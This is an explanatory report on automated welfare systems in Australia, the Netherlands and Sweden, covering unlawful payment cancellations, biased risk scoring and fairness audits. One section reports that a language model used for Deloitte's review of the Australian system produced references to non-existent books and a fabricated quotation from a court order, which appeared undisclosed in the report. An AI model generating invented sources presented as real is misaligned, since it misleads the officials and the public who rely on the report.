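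Parliament had been worried about automation and added a safeguard to the same Act. DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, had to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission on Robodebt reported, the secretary delayed the framework to match the government's wider work on automated decisions. The secretary had still not issued it in August 2025, more than three years after Parliament had required it. The Ombudsman thought DEWR could have issued one and revised it later.

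It is uncertain whether the safeguard would have prevented the fault. The draft framework required quality assurance for automated processes, but DEWR believed it already had most of the protections. If DEWR had issued the framework but kept the same tests, the cancellations would probably have continued.

### Ten months between the warning and the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the mismatch in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on the mismatch and received a draft in March 2024. The secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November.

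The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but had no doubt that it should have acted promptly on the March draft. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR had left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was wrong. If it had paused them and the lawyers had been wrong, the government would have paid some people a few weeks' benefit that it could have withheld.

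Between April 2022 and July 2024, the software made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the scheme, 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of jobseekers using providers. On these figures, First Nations jobseekers were more than four times as likely to have an unlawful cancellation as others with a provider. The software treated everyone who reached the last step alike, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, when providers gave out demerits or officials assessed people's circumstances and excuses.

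### Deloitte's review of the software

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the Australian arm of Deloitte to review the whole framework, for about A$440,000. Deloitte had to assess whether the policy, business rules and software delivered the framework in line with the law, identify urgent risks, compare the system with others and examine DEWR's oversight. DEWR already knew about the unlawful cancellations, so Deloitte did not have to discover them.

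Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which summarises the findings, states that the work was advisory, "not an audit", and offered no legal opinion. A separate legal review examined whether decisions were valid. Deloitte's team interviewed staff and reviewed documents and code, but saw only part of the older code and could not check live data.

The team found that programmers had repeatedly written fixes straight into the code, bypassing the part of the system designed to hold its rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. Nobody had a complete map of the code, so any change might have effects elsewhere. In one case, DEWR fixed an earlier error but introduced a new one, which wrongly penalised 73 people.

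DEWR had identified three faults that together affected 1,326 people, and Deloitte concluded that two of them came from the original 2018 design. The code did what its designers had specified, but they had translated the policy badly. Deloitte also found no sign that the system had ever allowed officials to exercise discretion, and it could not trace DEWR's business rules back to the legislation. It declined to give assurance about the software, the rules or DEWR's oversight.

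Even so, Deloitte advised against suspending the whole framework. It put the detected error rate at less than 0.01 per cent, compared with 5 to 6.5 per cent for people processing data by hand. This comparison is very weak. The 1,326 people are about 0.2 per cent of the 640,000 on the system in an average month, so the lower figure seems to count the same people again every month. That figure also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the software cancelled unlawfully, a type of decision for which the error rate after April 2022 was 100 per cent.

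### The invented references

Deloitte's full report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, which did not exist. Rudge suspected that an AI system had invented the book and alerted the press, according to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the price is in US dollars).

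Emails that DEWR later released show that on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about two non-existent books, a non-existent journal article and a wrongly titled article by Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member. Five days later the newspaper raised a more serious error. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order in the Amato case, which had ended Robodebt. The order contained neither the sentences nor those paragraphs, and Deloitte had misspelt the judge's name. In three places, it had also given the case the citation of an unrelated migration dispute. The government had conceded Amato's case, so there was no full judgment that the sentences could have come from.

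DEWR had checked the presentation of the footnotes before it accepted the report. On 1 July its staff sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine of them about broken links, but nobody seems to have looked up the books cited. When DEWR's staff later went through the references, they marked more than 40 entries for the full report as needing review. Many had only small faults, such as a wrong date or author's name, but others referred to works that the staff could not find.

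Deloitte's revised version, which appeared in early October, disclosed for the first time that the team had used a language model, an AI system that generates text, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It removed the false quotation and the references to non-existent works. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In *Apology* (2025), a letter to DEWR's secretary, Deloitte chief executive Joanne Gorton admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

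### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintained that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's substance. But a DEWR deputy secretary wrote to Deloitte about the damage to confidence in the findings and in DEWR's wider programme of reviews. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee, and said a first-year university student would be in deep trouble for such mistakes.

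The main technical findings probably still hold because they rest on code, internal documents and interviews, which a false reference to a law book does not affect. DEWR told the Ombudsman that its legal review and Deloitte's review were reaching conclusions similar to those of the Ombudsman's investigation. The Ombudsman separately established that the software had cancelled payments without prompting anyone to exercise discretion.

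The parts that depend on published research are harder to defend. Deloitte replaced the non-existent article, supposedly about social security and behaviour, with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office and another about regulation in general. If Deloitte could make that change without altering its argument, the argument was not based on the cited research. The sourcing for the comparison with human error is also unreliable, because the summary's footnote for the 5 to 6.5 per cent figure gives the wrong article title and swaps the two authors' first names. Readers also have to trust Deloitte's account of unpublished interviews and documents, which is harder after it misquoted a public court order.

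### A test that starts from the law

A single test case would have exposed the mismatch in April 2022: a jobseeker in the Penalty Zone misses a morning appointment for the third time without a reasonable excuse, but comes in that afternoon. Under the amended law, the system should have referred the decision on whether to cancel the jobseeker's payment to an official, but it cancelled the payment immediately.

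The Commonwealth Ombudsman already had a guide that told agencies to begin testing from the legislation, repeat the tests whenever they modified a system, and keep monitoring its decisions. Repeating tests only after a modification would have missed this fault, because DEWR had not changed the system. Agencies also need to test whenever the law is amended. To do this routinely, they need a register that links each section of the law to the code that carries it out, so that staff can go directly from a change in the section on persistent failures to the cancellation step. Deloitte found that nobody could trace the rules back to the law, which suggests that DEWR had no such register.

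The person who writes the test also has to read the amended law afresh. A tester who shared DEWR's belief that the amendment changed nothing would have entered "cancel" as the expected result, and the software would have passed. That is a good reason to have the test written by somebody who did not work on the amendment. A well-designed test could have shown that the software did not allow for an official's discretion, but not whether a provider had given out the demerits fairly.

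### Compensation and the return of the penalties

In June 2025 DEWR began writing to the 964 people. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances, because the compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. The others could send more evidence, and anyone with further losses, such as from having to borrow money, had to claim for them separately.

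The Ombudsman found this approach unfair and unreasonable because people had to find records from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter did not include the date of the cancellation. The second report also criticised the decisions that led to the cancellations. Providers had given Services Australia too little information about people's circumstances, and officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions.

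The 964 may be a small part of the total. In September 2024, DEWR had also paused a different kind of cancellation, for people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. The software had started the four weeks too early, so people had two fewer days to respond. After this pause, errors in DEWR's internal processes led to wrongful cancellations for another 45 people. The Ombudsman's second report refers to an analysis, published by *The Guardian*, that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000.

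In December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as homelessness and domestic violence before reducing or cancelling a payment. DEWR also promised to remove automation where the law required it. In October 2026, the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

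On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed the four-week cancellations, along with suspensions for refusing work. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, had said in August that he would restart paused penalties only once he was satisfied that the decisions and software would comply with the law. The Antipoverty Centre and other groups that sit on DEWR's own advisory body objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), that DEWR had not adequately shown how its processes dealt with unlawful decisions. They noted that more than 80,000 people's payments had ended under these rules in a single year before the pause. People Matters reported that the penalties for persistent failures, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman had found unlawful, are due to return in the first quarter of 2027.

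## Home-address checks on Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Some students claim the larger grant using an address where they do not live. From 2012 to June 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose whose address to check. Unlike the childcare benefit model, which used nationality directly, this score contained no information about a student's origin. Even so, 86 per cent of the students whom DUO found to have misused the grant in 2014 had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Among all students with the grant, the share was 22 per cent. These figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

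### How DUO scored a student

DUO developed the score in 2009 and 2010, after members of parliament asked about misuse of the grant. According to Algorithm Audit's first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), staff chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students, such as pairs of families whose children had registered at each other's addresses. They then set the weights using data on 934 students, but no surviving document explains how they picked those students.

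Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

- **R₁** depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities.
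- **R₂** depends on age and on the distance to the parents' home. It ranges from 5 to 120 and is highest for young students who live close to their parents.
- **R₃** adds up to 30 points in certain cases where DUO's record of a student's age differed from the municipal register. For most students it is zero.

DUO classed a score of 80 or more as very high risk and a score from 60 to 79 as high risk. Two 19-year-olds could get very different results:

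| | Vocational student (MBO 1–2), 800 metres from parents | University student, 30 km from parents |
|---|---|---|
| Age and distance (R₂) | 95 | 25 |
| Education (R₁) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Score | 114 | 20 |
| Risk category | Very high | Low |

If both lived 7 km from their parents, each would have an R₂ of 65. The vocational student would score 78 and the university student 52, so only the vocational student would count as high risk, purely because of the type of course.

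In 2014, 63 per cent of MBO 1–2 students with the grant had a non-European migration background, compared with 13 per cent at research universities. The share was also much higher among students who lived near their parents. Students with this background were older on average, and older students got lower scores, but this did not cancel out the effects of education type and distance from parents.

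### From the list to the home visit

DUO's staff went through a list of students for each region, starting with the highest scores, and decided by hand whom to check. They could see each student's name. They skipped student houses, care institutions, couples and students with children, and looked for signs such as many residents in a small home, registration at a relative's address and, again, a short distance to the parents.

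Outside inspectors then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it could reclaim part of the grant and impose a fine. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a review for the education ministry, found that a few employees handled the analysis, the selection and the final decision with little internal control. Nobody could reproduce their selection of students for visits.

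### Why earlier reviews saw no discrimination

In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO examined whether the score discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not. It seems not to have considered indirect discrimination. When the minister asked about its selection methods in 2022, DUO replied that it saw no sign that it used characteristics derived from nationality. It added that its own bias was hard for it to judge and that a third party should investigate, but PwC found no evidence that anyone did. The 2023 government audit covered only data protection.

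The criteria were public from 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO about them. Publication did little good because the criteria look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how they correlate with students' origins. For example, it seems reasonable to suspect that a student registered near her parents still lives with them.

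Some officials had seen the pattern, however. PwC found a document from February 2010 showing that the method mostly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In June 2010, a handover document listed as a risk that misuse appeared to be more common among minorities, but a later version from the same month left this out. The ministry did not mention it in its progress reports to parliament. Algorithm Audit had found no awareness of the problem inside DUO, but PwC's account is probably more reliable on this point because PwC had about 3,500 documents and held 52 interviews, while Algorithm Audit had seen about 125 documents.

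DUO could have found the pattern in students' objections, but it processed them on paper and rarely analysed them together. The students' lawyers were better placed to notice it. Journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency asked lawyers about their clients in these cases and reported in June 2023 that 367 out of 376 had a migration background. This was a good indication of the pattern, although people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. Algorithm Audit later found that 79 to 85 per cent of the students who objected had a non-European migration background, depending on the year. After the news reports, DUO stopped using the score and checked only students it had selected at random.

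### PwC's comparison of neighbourhoods

The ministry asked PwC whether the process could lead to direct or indirect discrimination. DUO held no data on students' origin, so PwC compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background with students from neighbourhoods where few did. It applied the "80 per cent rule", which American government agencies have used since 1978. It divided the majority group's chance of selection by the minority group's and treated a result below 80 per cent as disproportionate. For example, if DUO selected 1 per cent of the majority and 1.5 per cent of the minority, the result would be 67 per cent.

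The manual selection consistently failed this test, while the score failed it only in some years. PwC also found that 69 per cent of the selected students had not misused the grant. That proportion was fairly constant from 2012 to 2023, but DUO did not change its method.

A neighbourhood is a rough proxy for a person's origin. A student of Dutch descent in a diverse district counts towards the minority group, which tends to make the measured difference too small. PwC therefore called the bias only "plausible", and the minister apologised on the basis of that finding in March 2024.

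### What the score, the selection and the visits each added

Two months later, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on students' actual origins. Previously, as Erasmus Magazine noted, researchers and journalists had relied on surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit used the new data to follow the 2014 students through the process:

| Stage | Students | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
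| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored high or very high | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit. The difference in scores contributed to the difference in selection, so Algorithm Audit compared students in the same risk group to see what manual selection added. Students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected among those with high scores, and 1.8 times as likely among those with low scores.

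The score could still explain part of the 5.5, because staff started at the top of the list, where these students were more common. But these students made up only 43.5 per cent of the very-high category, compared with 73.9 per cent of the high-scoring students whom staff selected, so the order of the list is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The staff's instructions probably explain some of the bias. Students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit, so DUO was in effect counting distance twice. Skipping student houses also mattered, since their residents often choose new housemates themselves and, according to PwC, mostly have no migration background. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, though its study did not cover the cause of the bias.

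In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, yet 3.6 times as likely to be selected. The 0.9 is misleading because students whose parents' address was unknown automatically scored zero, and many of them were refugees or other migrants. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories.

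The results of the visits are harder to interpret. Going by the 2014 figures, DUO found misuse by about 60 per cent of the visited students with a non-European background and 17 per cent of the others. In 2019 the rates were about 51 and 32 per cent. Staff may have been good at picking the right people, or inspectors may have judged similar evidence more harshly for students with a non-European background. In its own records from 2013, DUO mentioned "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. Algorithm Audit could not test whether inspectors were harsher, but it found that DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups, which is modest evidence against a double standard.

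Many of the home visits were to students who had done nothing wrong. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse.

### Whether DUO could justify its criteria

A large disparity does not by itself make a rule unlawful. Van der Linden sets out the legal test in *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën*, a position paper for a parliamentary round table. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice particularly affects people with such a characteristic and has no objective justification. To justify the practice, an authority must show that the practice has a legitimate aim, that the distinction is proportionate and that no less intrusive method would achieve that aim.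 Van der Linden argues that a statistical correlation is not enough to justify such a distinction in enforcement.

Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice found that the rule discriminated indirectly against women, who made up more than 80 per cent of part-timers.

Preventing misuse of grants is a legitimate aim, and the highest Dutch court for social security cases allows risk profiling under certain conditions. DUO had difficulty showing that its criteria were suitable. A random sample could provide that evidence, because it also includes students with low risk scores. The cases DUO had already found could not, because it had looked mostly among young vocational students living near their parents.

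DUO did draw random samples, in 2010, 2014 and 2017, but mainly to measure how effective its checks were and how much money was still at risk. It apparently did not use them to test the individual criteria. Algorithm Audit did this in 2024 with the last two samples, of 387 and 293 students:

- **Age:** there was too little evidence of a difference in misuse between the age groups.
- **Education:** there were significant differences in 2014 but not in 2017, which the researchers considered too inconsistent to justify profiling.
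- **Distance:** some categories had a consistent and significant link with misuse, though DUO would have needed to define the categories more carefully.

The samples were too small to settle the matter. Only 3.6 per cent of the students in the 2014 sample, about 14 people across all the categories, had misused the grant. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3 and 6 per cent requires about 750 students in each group. DUO made 2,810 targeted visits in 2014, so it had the capacity for such a test.

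DUO's best argument was that its checks worked. In 2014 they found misuse by 38.9 per cent of the selected students, more than ten times the rate in the random sample. But that result reflects the score and the manual selection together. It does not show that any one criterion, such as type of education, helped to find misuse, or that a less discriminatory method would have done worse.

The data protection authority published its conclusion in November 2024. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands: AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*, it found that DUO had based the criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification and had therefore violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The authority counted about 21,500 students whom DUO selected and checked between 2013 and 2022.

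### Testing for a proxy without data on origin

As van der Linden notes, an investigator looking for a proxy needs data on the characteristic that the model must not use. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, and an agency that collected it for every student would create a new risk of misuse.

Algorithm Audit had rejected an estimate based on postcodes as too unreliable, so it could not determine in its first report whether the process was biased by origin. For the second report, DUO sent its data to Statistics Netherlands, which held records of where people and their parents were born. The statistics office linked the two datasets and returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and left out groups of fewer than ten. Neither DUO nor the researchers learned any individual student's origin.

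Group totals worked well for measuring the disparity at each stage. They could not reveal bias against students whose grandparents were migrants, because the statistics office counts those students as being of Dutch origin. They also make it harder to analyse several characteristics at once.

Holstege and colleagues tried to find groups that the score treats differently without using data on students' origins. Their software repeatedly split the students into clusters, and they kept back a fifth of the data to check that the differences between clusters were not due to chance. For 2014 the software found three clusters, in which 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students were high-risk. After the clustering, the researchers used national statistics to estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster, which was 10, 17 and 41 per cent respectively.

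The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The software clustered students by education, age and distance, and the score was calculated from almost the same information, so the software was bound to find groups with high and low scores. An auditor can use the clusters to decide which students to ask about. But without the national statistics, the auditor would still have had to guess that the third cluster contained many students with a migration background. The researchers present the method as a starting point for human experts and say it cannot establish discrimination.

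Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a June letter to parliament, shows that the Dutch interior ministry was still examining when the law allows agencies to use sensitive data to test for bias. Some agencies had begun testing, but not yet as a permanent part of their work. The ministry is helping to develop a technical standard for these tests.

### Repayment and damages

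On 29 October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit against a student, because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection process. The education ministry described the ruling in its letter *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The ruling applied to one case, but in November the government decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. It set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. DUO began the repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish reviewing the cases in 2028.

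In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages. The letter from the education ministry, Ministerie van OCW (2026), sets out the offers:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit, no fine or repayment demand | 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit followed by a fine or repayment demand | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during the trials of 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | The same amounts, but only on request |

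Students who did live with their parents can also get the money, because the government treats all the evidence as unlawfully obtained. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubted that it could judge them objectively. The ministry planned to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. It expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration.

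## Fraud scoring at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency

DUO scored students for more than ten years before anyone outside the agency compared the origins of the students it checked with those of students in general. In Sweden, a government inspectorate made a similar comparison in 2018 for a model that selected benefit claims for investigation, and concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, rejected the finding and kept using machine learning to select these claims until the summer of 2025.

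### From an application to an investigation

Swedish parents who stay home from work with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) pays nearly 9 billion kronor a year to about 900,000 parents, according to its report *Bidragsbrott* (2025). Parents declare on their honour that the child is ill, and the agency normally relies on what they write in the application. This gets them their money quickly and spares doctors and preschools from writing certificates. In a memo on incorrect payments, Försäkringskassan (2019) acknowledged that it could not check all these statements at a reasonable cost.

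In 2013, the agency began using machine learning to choose which claims to check. The model gave each application a risk score. Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system* reports that applications with the highest scores went to the "control" department, which handles suspected crime, while those with lower scores went to ordinary case workers, who did not presume that the parent had cheated. The score therefore affected both whether the agency checked a family's claim and how much suspicion the family faced.

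Control investigators could read a parent's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. The agency also makes checks before it pays this benefit, which could delay a family's money. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* described parents who could not cover basic essentials and did not know that an algorithm had flagged them.

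Häkkinen Skans and Johansson (2018), in *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring*, found that parents whom the agency had checked at random were less likely to claim this benefit again in the near future. The checks may have discouraged false claims, or deterred honest parents from claiming money they were entitled to.

### The inspectorate's finding

The Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF) has supervised the agency since 2009. It can investigate on its own initiative, but it does not examine individual cases and cannot impose sanctions or issue binding rules, according to *Det här är Inspektionen för socialförsäkringen* by its director-general, Ighe (2022). The agency could therefore lawfully ignore ISF's conclusions.

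For its 2018 report, ISF obtained data on 6,129 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data recorded whether each investigation had found a mistake. The random cases showed how common mistakes were in each group.

ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes that the model had helped to find. Suppose men and women each make 20,000 mistakes, and the model helps the agency find 230 of the men's and 330 of the women's. Women then make 50 per cent of the mistakes but account for 59 per cent of those found. From its comparison, ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment" (translation by Lighthouse Reports).

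The agency replied that it was unclear whether ISF had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". ISF's test is mathematically equivalent to a very common one, although researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes found with its share of all mistakes. These shares can match only if the model catches the same proportion of mistakes in every group, which researchers routinely test for. In the example, the agency finds 1.15 per cent of the men's mistakes and 1.65 per cent of the women's.

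ISF's criterion covers only people who made a mistake, so it cannot measure how often the model led to investigations of people who had made none.

In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee called the fraud scoring "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people and was breaching the GDPR. The agency kept the system running after both warnings.

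### How journalists obtained the data

Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021. Over the next three years it sent dozens of freedom-of-information requests and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests and would not release the model's code, its input variables or even the number of people it had flagged. It once told the journalists that information they had requested was confidential, although it had already published that information in its annual reports.

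The journalists then asked ISF for the data behind its 2018 report. ISF provided it, although the Social Insurance Agency had refused to release the same dataset. ISF supplied a separate version for each characteristic, such as gender, income or education. The journalists could not link the versions, so they could not tell whether, for instance, women of foreign background fared worse than other women.

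Lighthouse tested the data against six definitions of fairness and found significant differences between groups on all of them. Three of the measures are easy to compare:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of selection if there was no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
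| Foreign background | Swedish background | nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree | University degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 2.97 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

"Foreign background" means that the person, or both parents, were born abroad.

### Counting people wrongly flagged

The fourth column compares false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the number of people flagged without a mistake, divided by everyone in the group who made no mistake. The invented example from above, extended to 100,000 applicants of each sex, gives ratios close to the real ones for women and men:

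| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants with no mistake | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 400 | 620 |
| Flagged, mistake found | 230 | 330 |
| Flagged, no mistake | 170 | 290 |
| False positive rate | 0.21% | 0.36% |
| Share of flags that were right | 57.5% | 53.2% |

The model flags 21 out of every 10,000 men who filled in the form correctly, and 36 out of every 10,000 such women. Both risks are small, and in practice the model selected only about half a per cent of the 977,730 people who applied in 2017. A Swedish parent was therefore very unlikely to be investigated because of the model, but innocent women were much more likely to be investigated than innocent men.

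The evidence of unfairness is clearest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was less often correct when it flagged them than when it flagged men. An older experiment also gives no reason to single women out. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) used random checks from spring 2006 to estimate that 28 per cent of men's use of the benefit was unjustified, compared with 19 per cent of women's.

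The model was right more often when it flagged people of foreign background than when it flagged people of Swedish background. Yet people of foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as people of Swedish background who had made none, because the model selected so many more people of foreign background. An agency that checks only how many of its flags are right would see nothing wrong. People of foreign background may have made more mistakes on average, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because Lighthouse found that they accounted for a larger share of the people selected than of the mistakes in the random sample. The same was true of people on low incomes and people without degrees.

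The analysis used data from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer, so the pattern may have changed by the time the investigation came out in November 2024. Lighthouse also could not say why the model favoured some groups over others, because it had neither the code nor the input variables.

### The agency's own fairness test

After ISF's review, the agency designed a test of its own, which Lighthouse obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The test has up to three steps:

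1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected by the model. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. If a group fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. A difference of more than 10 points is a second failure.
3. If a group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

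In the invented example, women are 50 per cent of applicants and 61 per cent of those flagged. The model easily passes the first step, so the agency would not go on to the second. The model would pass that too, because women account for 59 per cent of the mistakes found, which is well within the second limit. Neither step measures how often the model flags people who have made no mistake.

When Lighthouse applied the first two steps to the real 2017 data, only people with a degree, whose share had halved, failed the first step, and every group passed the second. The agency could therefore have approved the model that ISF had found unequal. Lighthouse calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still meet the thresholds.

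### Whether selection is a disadvantage

Anders Viseth, the agency's head of analytics, did not dispute the journalists' calculations. He argued that being selected was not a disadvantage, because an official examined each case and made the final decision. The agency told Computer Weekly that the system complied fully with Swedish law, that a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation, and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them.

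An official's review protects an innocent parent from losing the benefit permanently, but the parent may have to pay rent without it while waiting, and the agency may already have interviewed the neighbours. The agency's position is also hard to reconcile with its equal-treatment test, which would have little purpose if selection did people no harm. When Lighthouse asked why it had created the test, the agency answered only that doing so was "appropriate".

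Viseth also argued that the models were among the most accurate the agency had, and that the agency had to use its resources cost-effectively. A model can easily do better than random selection, which is a good reason to use a model but a much weaker reason to use this particular one, because the agency published no comparison with a version that spread the wrong flags more evenly.

The agency also pointed to the scale of the fraud, which it estimated at about 800 million kronor a year for this benefit. Lighthouse found that this estimate came from a random sample in which case workers had not investigated intent. Instead, the agency had counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more wrongly paid days. It classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as intentional on that basis, but a threshold of four days would have lowered the share to just over 6 per cent.

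In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and reported 1,686 of them to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Fraud may be more common than these numbers suggest, since intent is difficult to prove in court, but they show that the agency had little firm evidence for the figure it used to justify the system.

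### What secrecy protected

The agency said it kept details of the system secret because cheats could evade detection if they knew how it worked. It told Computer Weekly that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had upheld this position. The argument is reasonable for some information. For example, if parents knew that claiming more than a certain number of days raised their score, a dishonest parent could claim fewer days to avoid detection.

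The agency's argument that disclosure would help people cheat is far less convincing for fairness results. A man planning to cheat gains almost nothing from learning that the model selects women more often, because he cannot change his sex on the application. ISF had already published such results for the same benefit, and the agency never explained how newer ones would help anyone cheat.

Secrecy also prevented the agency from defending itself. If it had corrected the model after 2018, it could have shown the improvement by releasing figures from a later year. When the journalists asked Viseth whether the agency should be more transparent, he replied, "I don't think we need to be."

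### How the model came to be withdrawn

Amnesty International (2024), which had helped review the journalists' method, called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. In January 2025 Isabell Mixter, a Left Party member of parliament, asked social insurance minister Anna Tenje whether she would act. Tenje announced no measures in response to the findings on bias in her reply, *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (Socialdepartementet). She noted that an official always checked a flagged claim before a decision, and that parliament had now given the agency an explicit legal basis for using personal data in its checks. She assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly.

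The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse article and asked how the agency selected claims, what personal data it used and whether it had carried out a data protection impact assessment. IMY asked the agency to describe its current practice and planned to ask more precise questions about legality later. It could have issued a reprimand, ordered changes or imposed a fine.

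IMY never sent those questions. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, some weeks after IMY's letter. IMY closed the case in a two-page decision without establishing whether the agency had ever written an impact assessment. One of IMY's lawyers said any risks with the system had ceased. That was true for future applicants, but ending the model's use did nothing for parents the agency had already investigated. IMY could have examined past use, as the Dutch authority did when it fined the tax administration more than a year after the childcare model was abandoned.

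The agency gave a different reason for the withdrawal. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a spokesperson said the agency had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back because employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Employer records could also be better for honest parents, since they show whether a particular parent was off work, whereas a risk score is based on what other people did.

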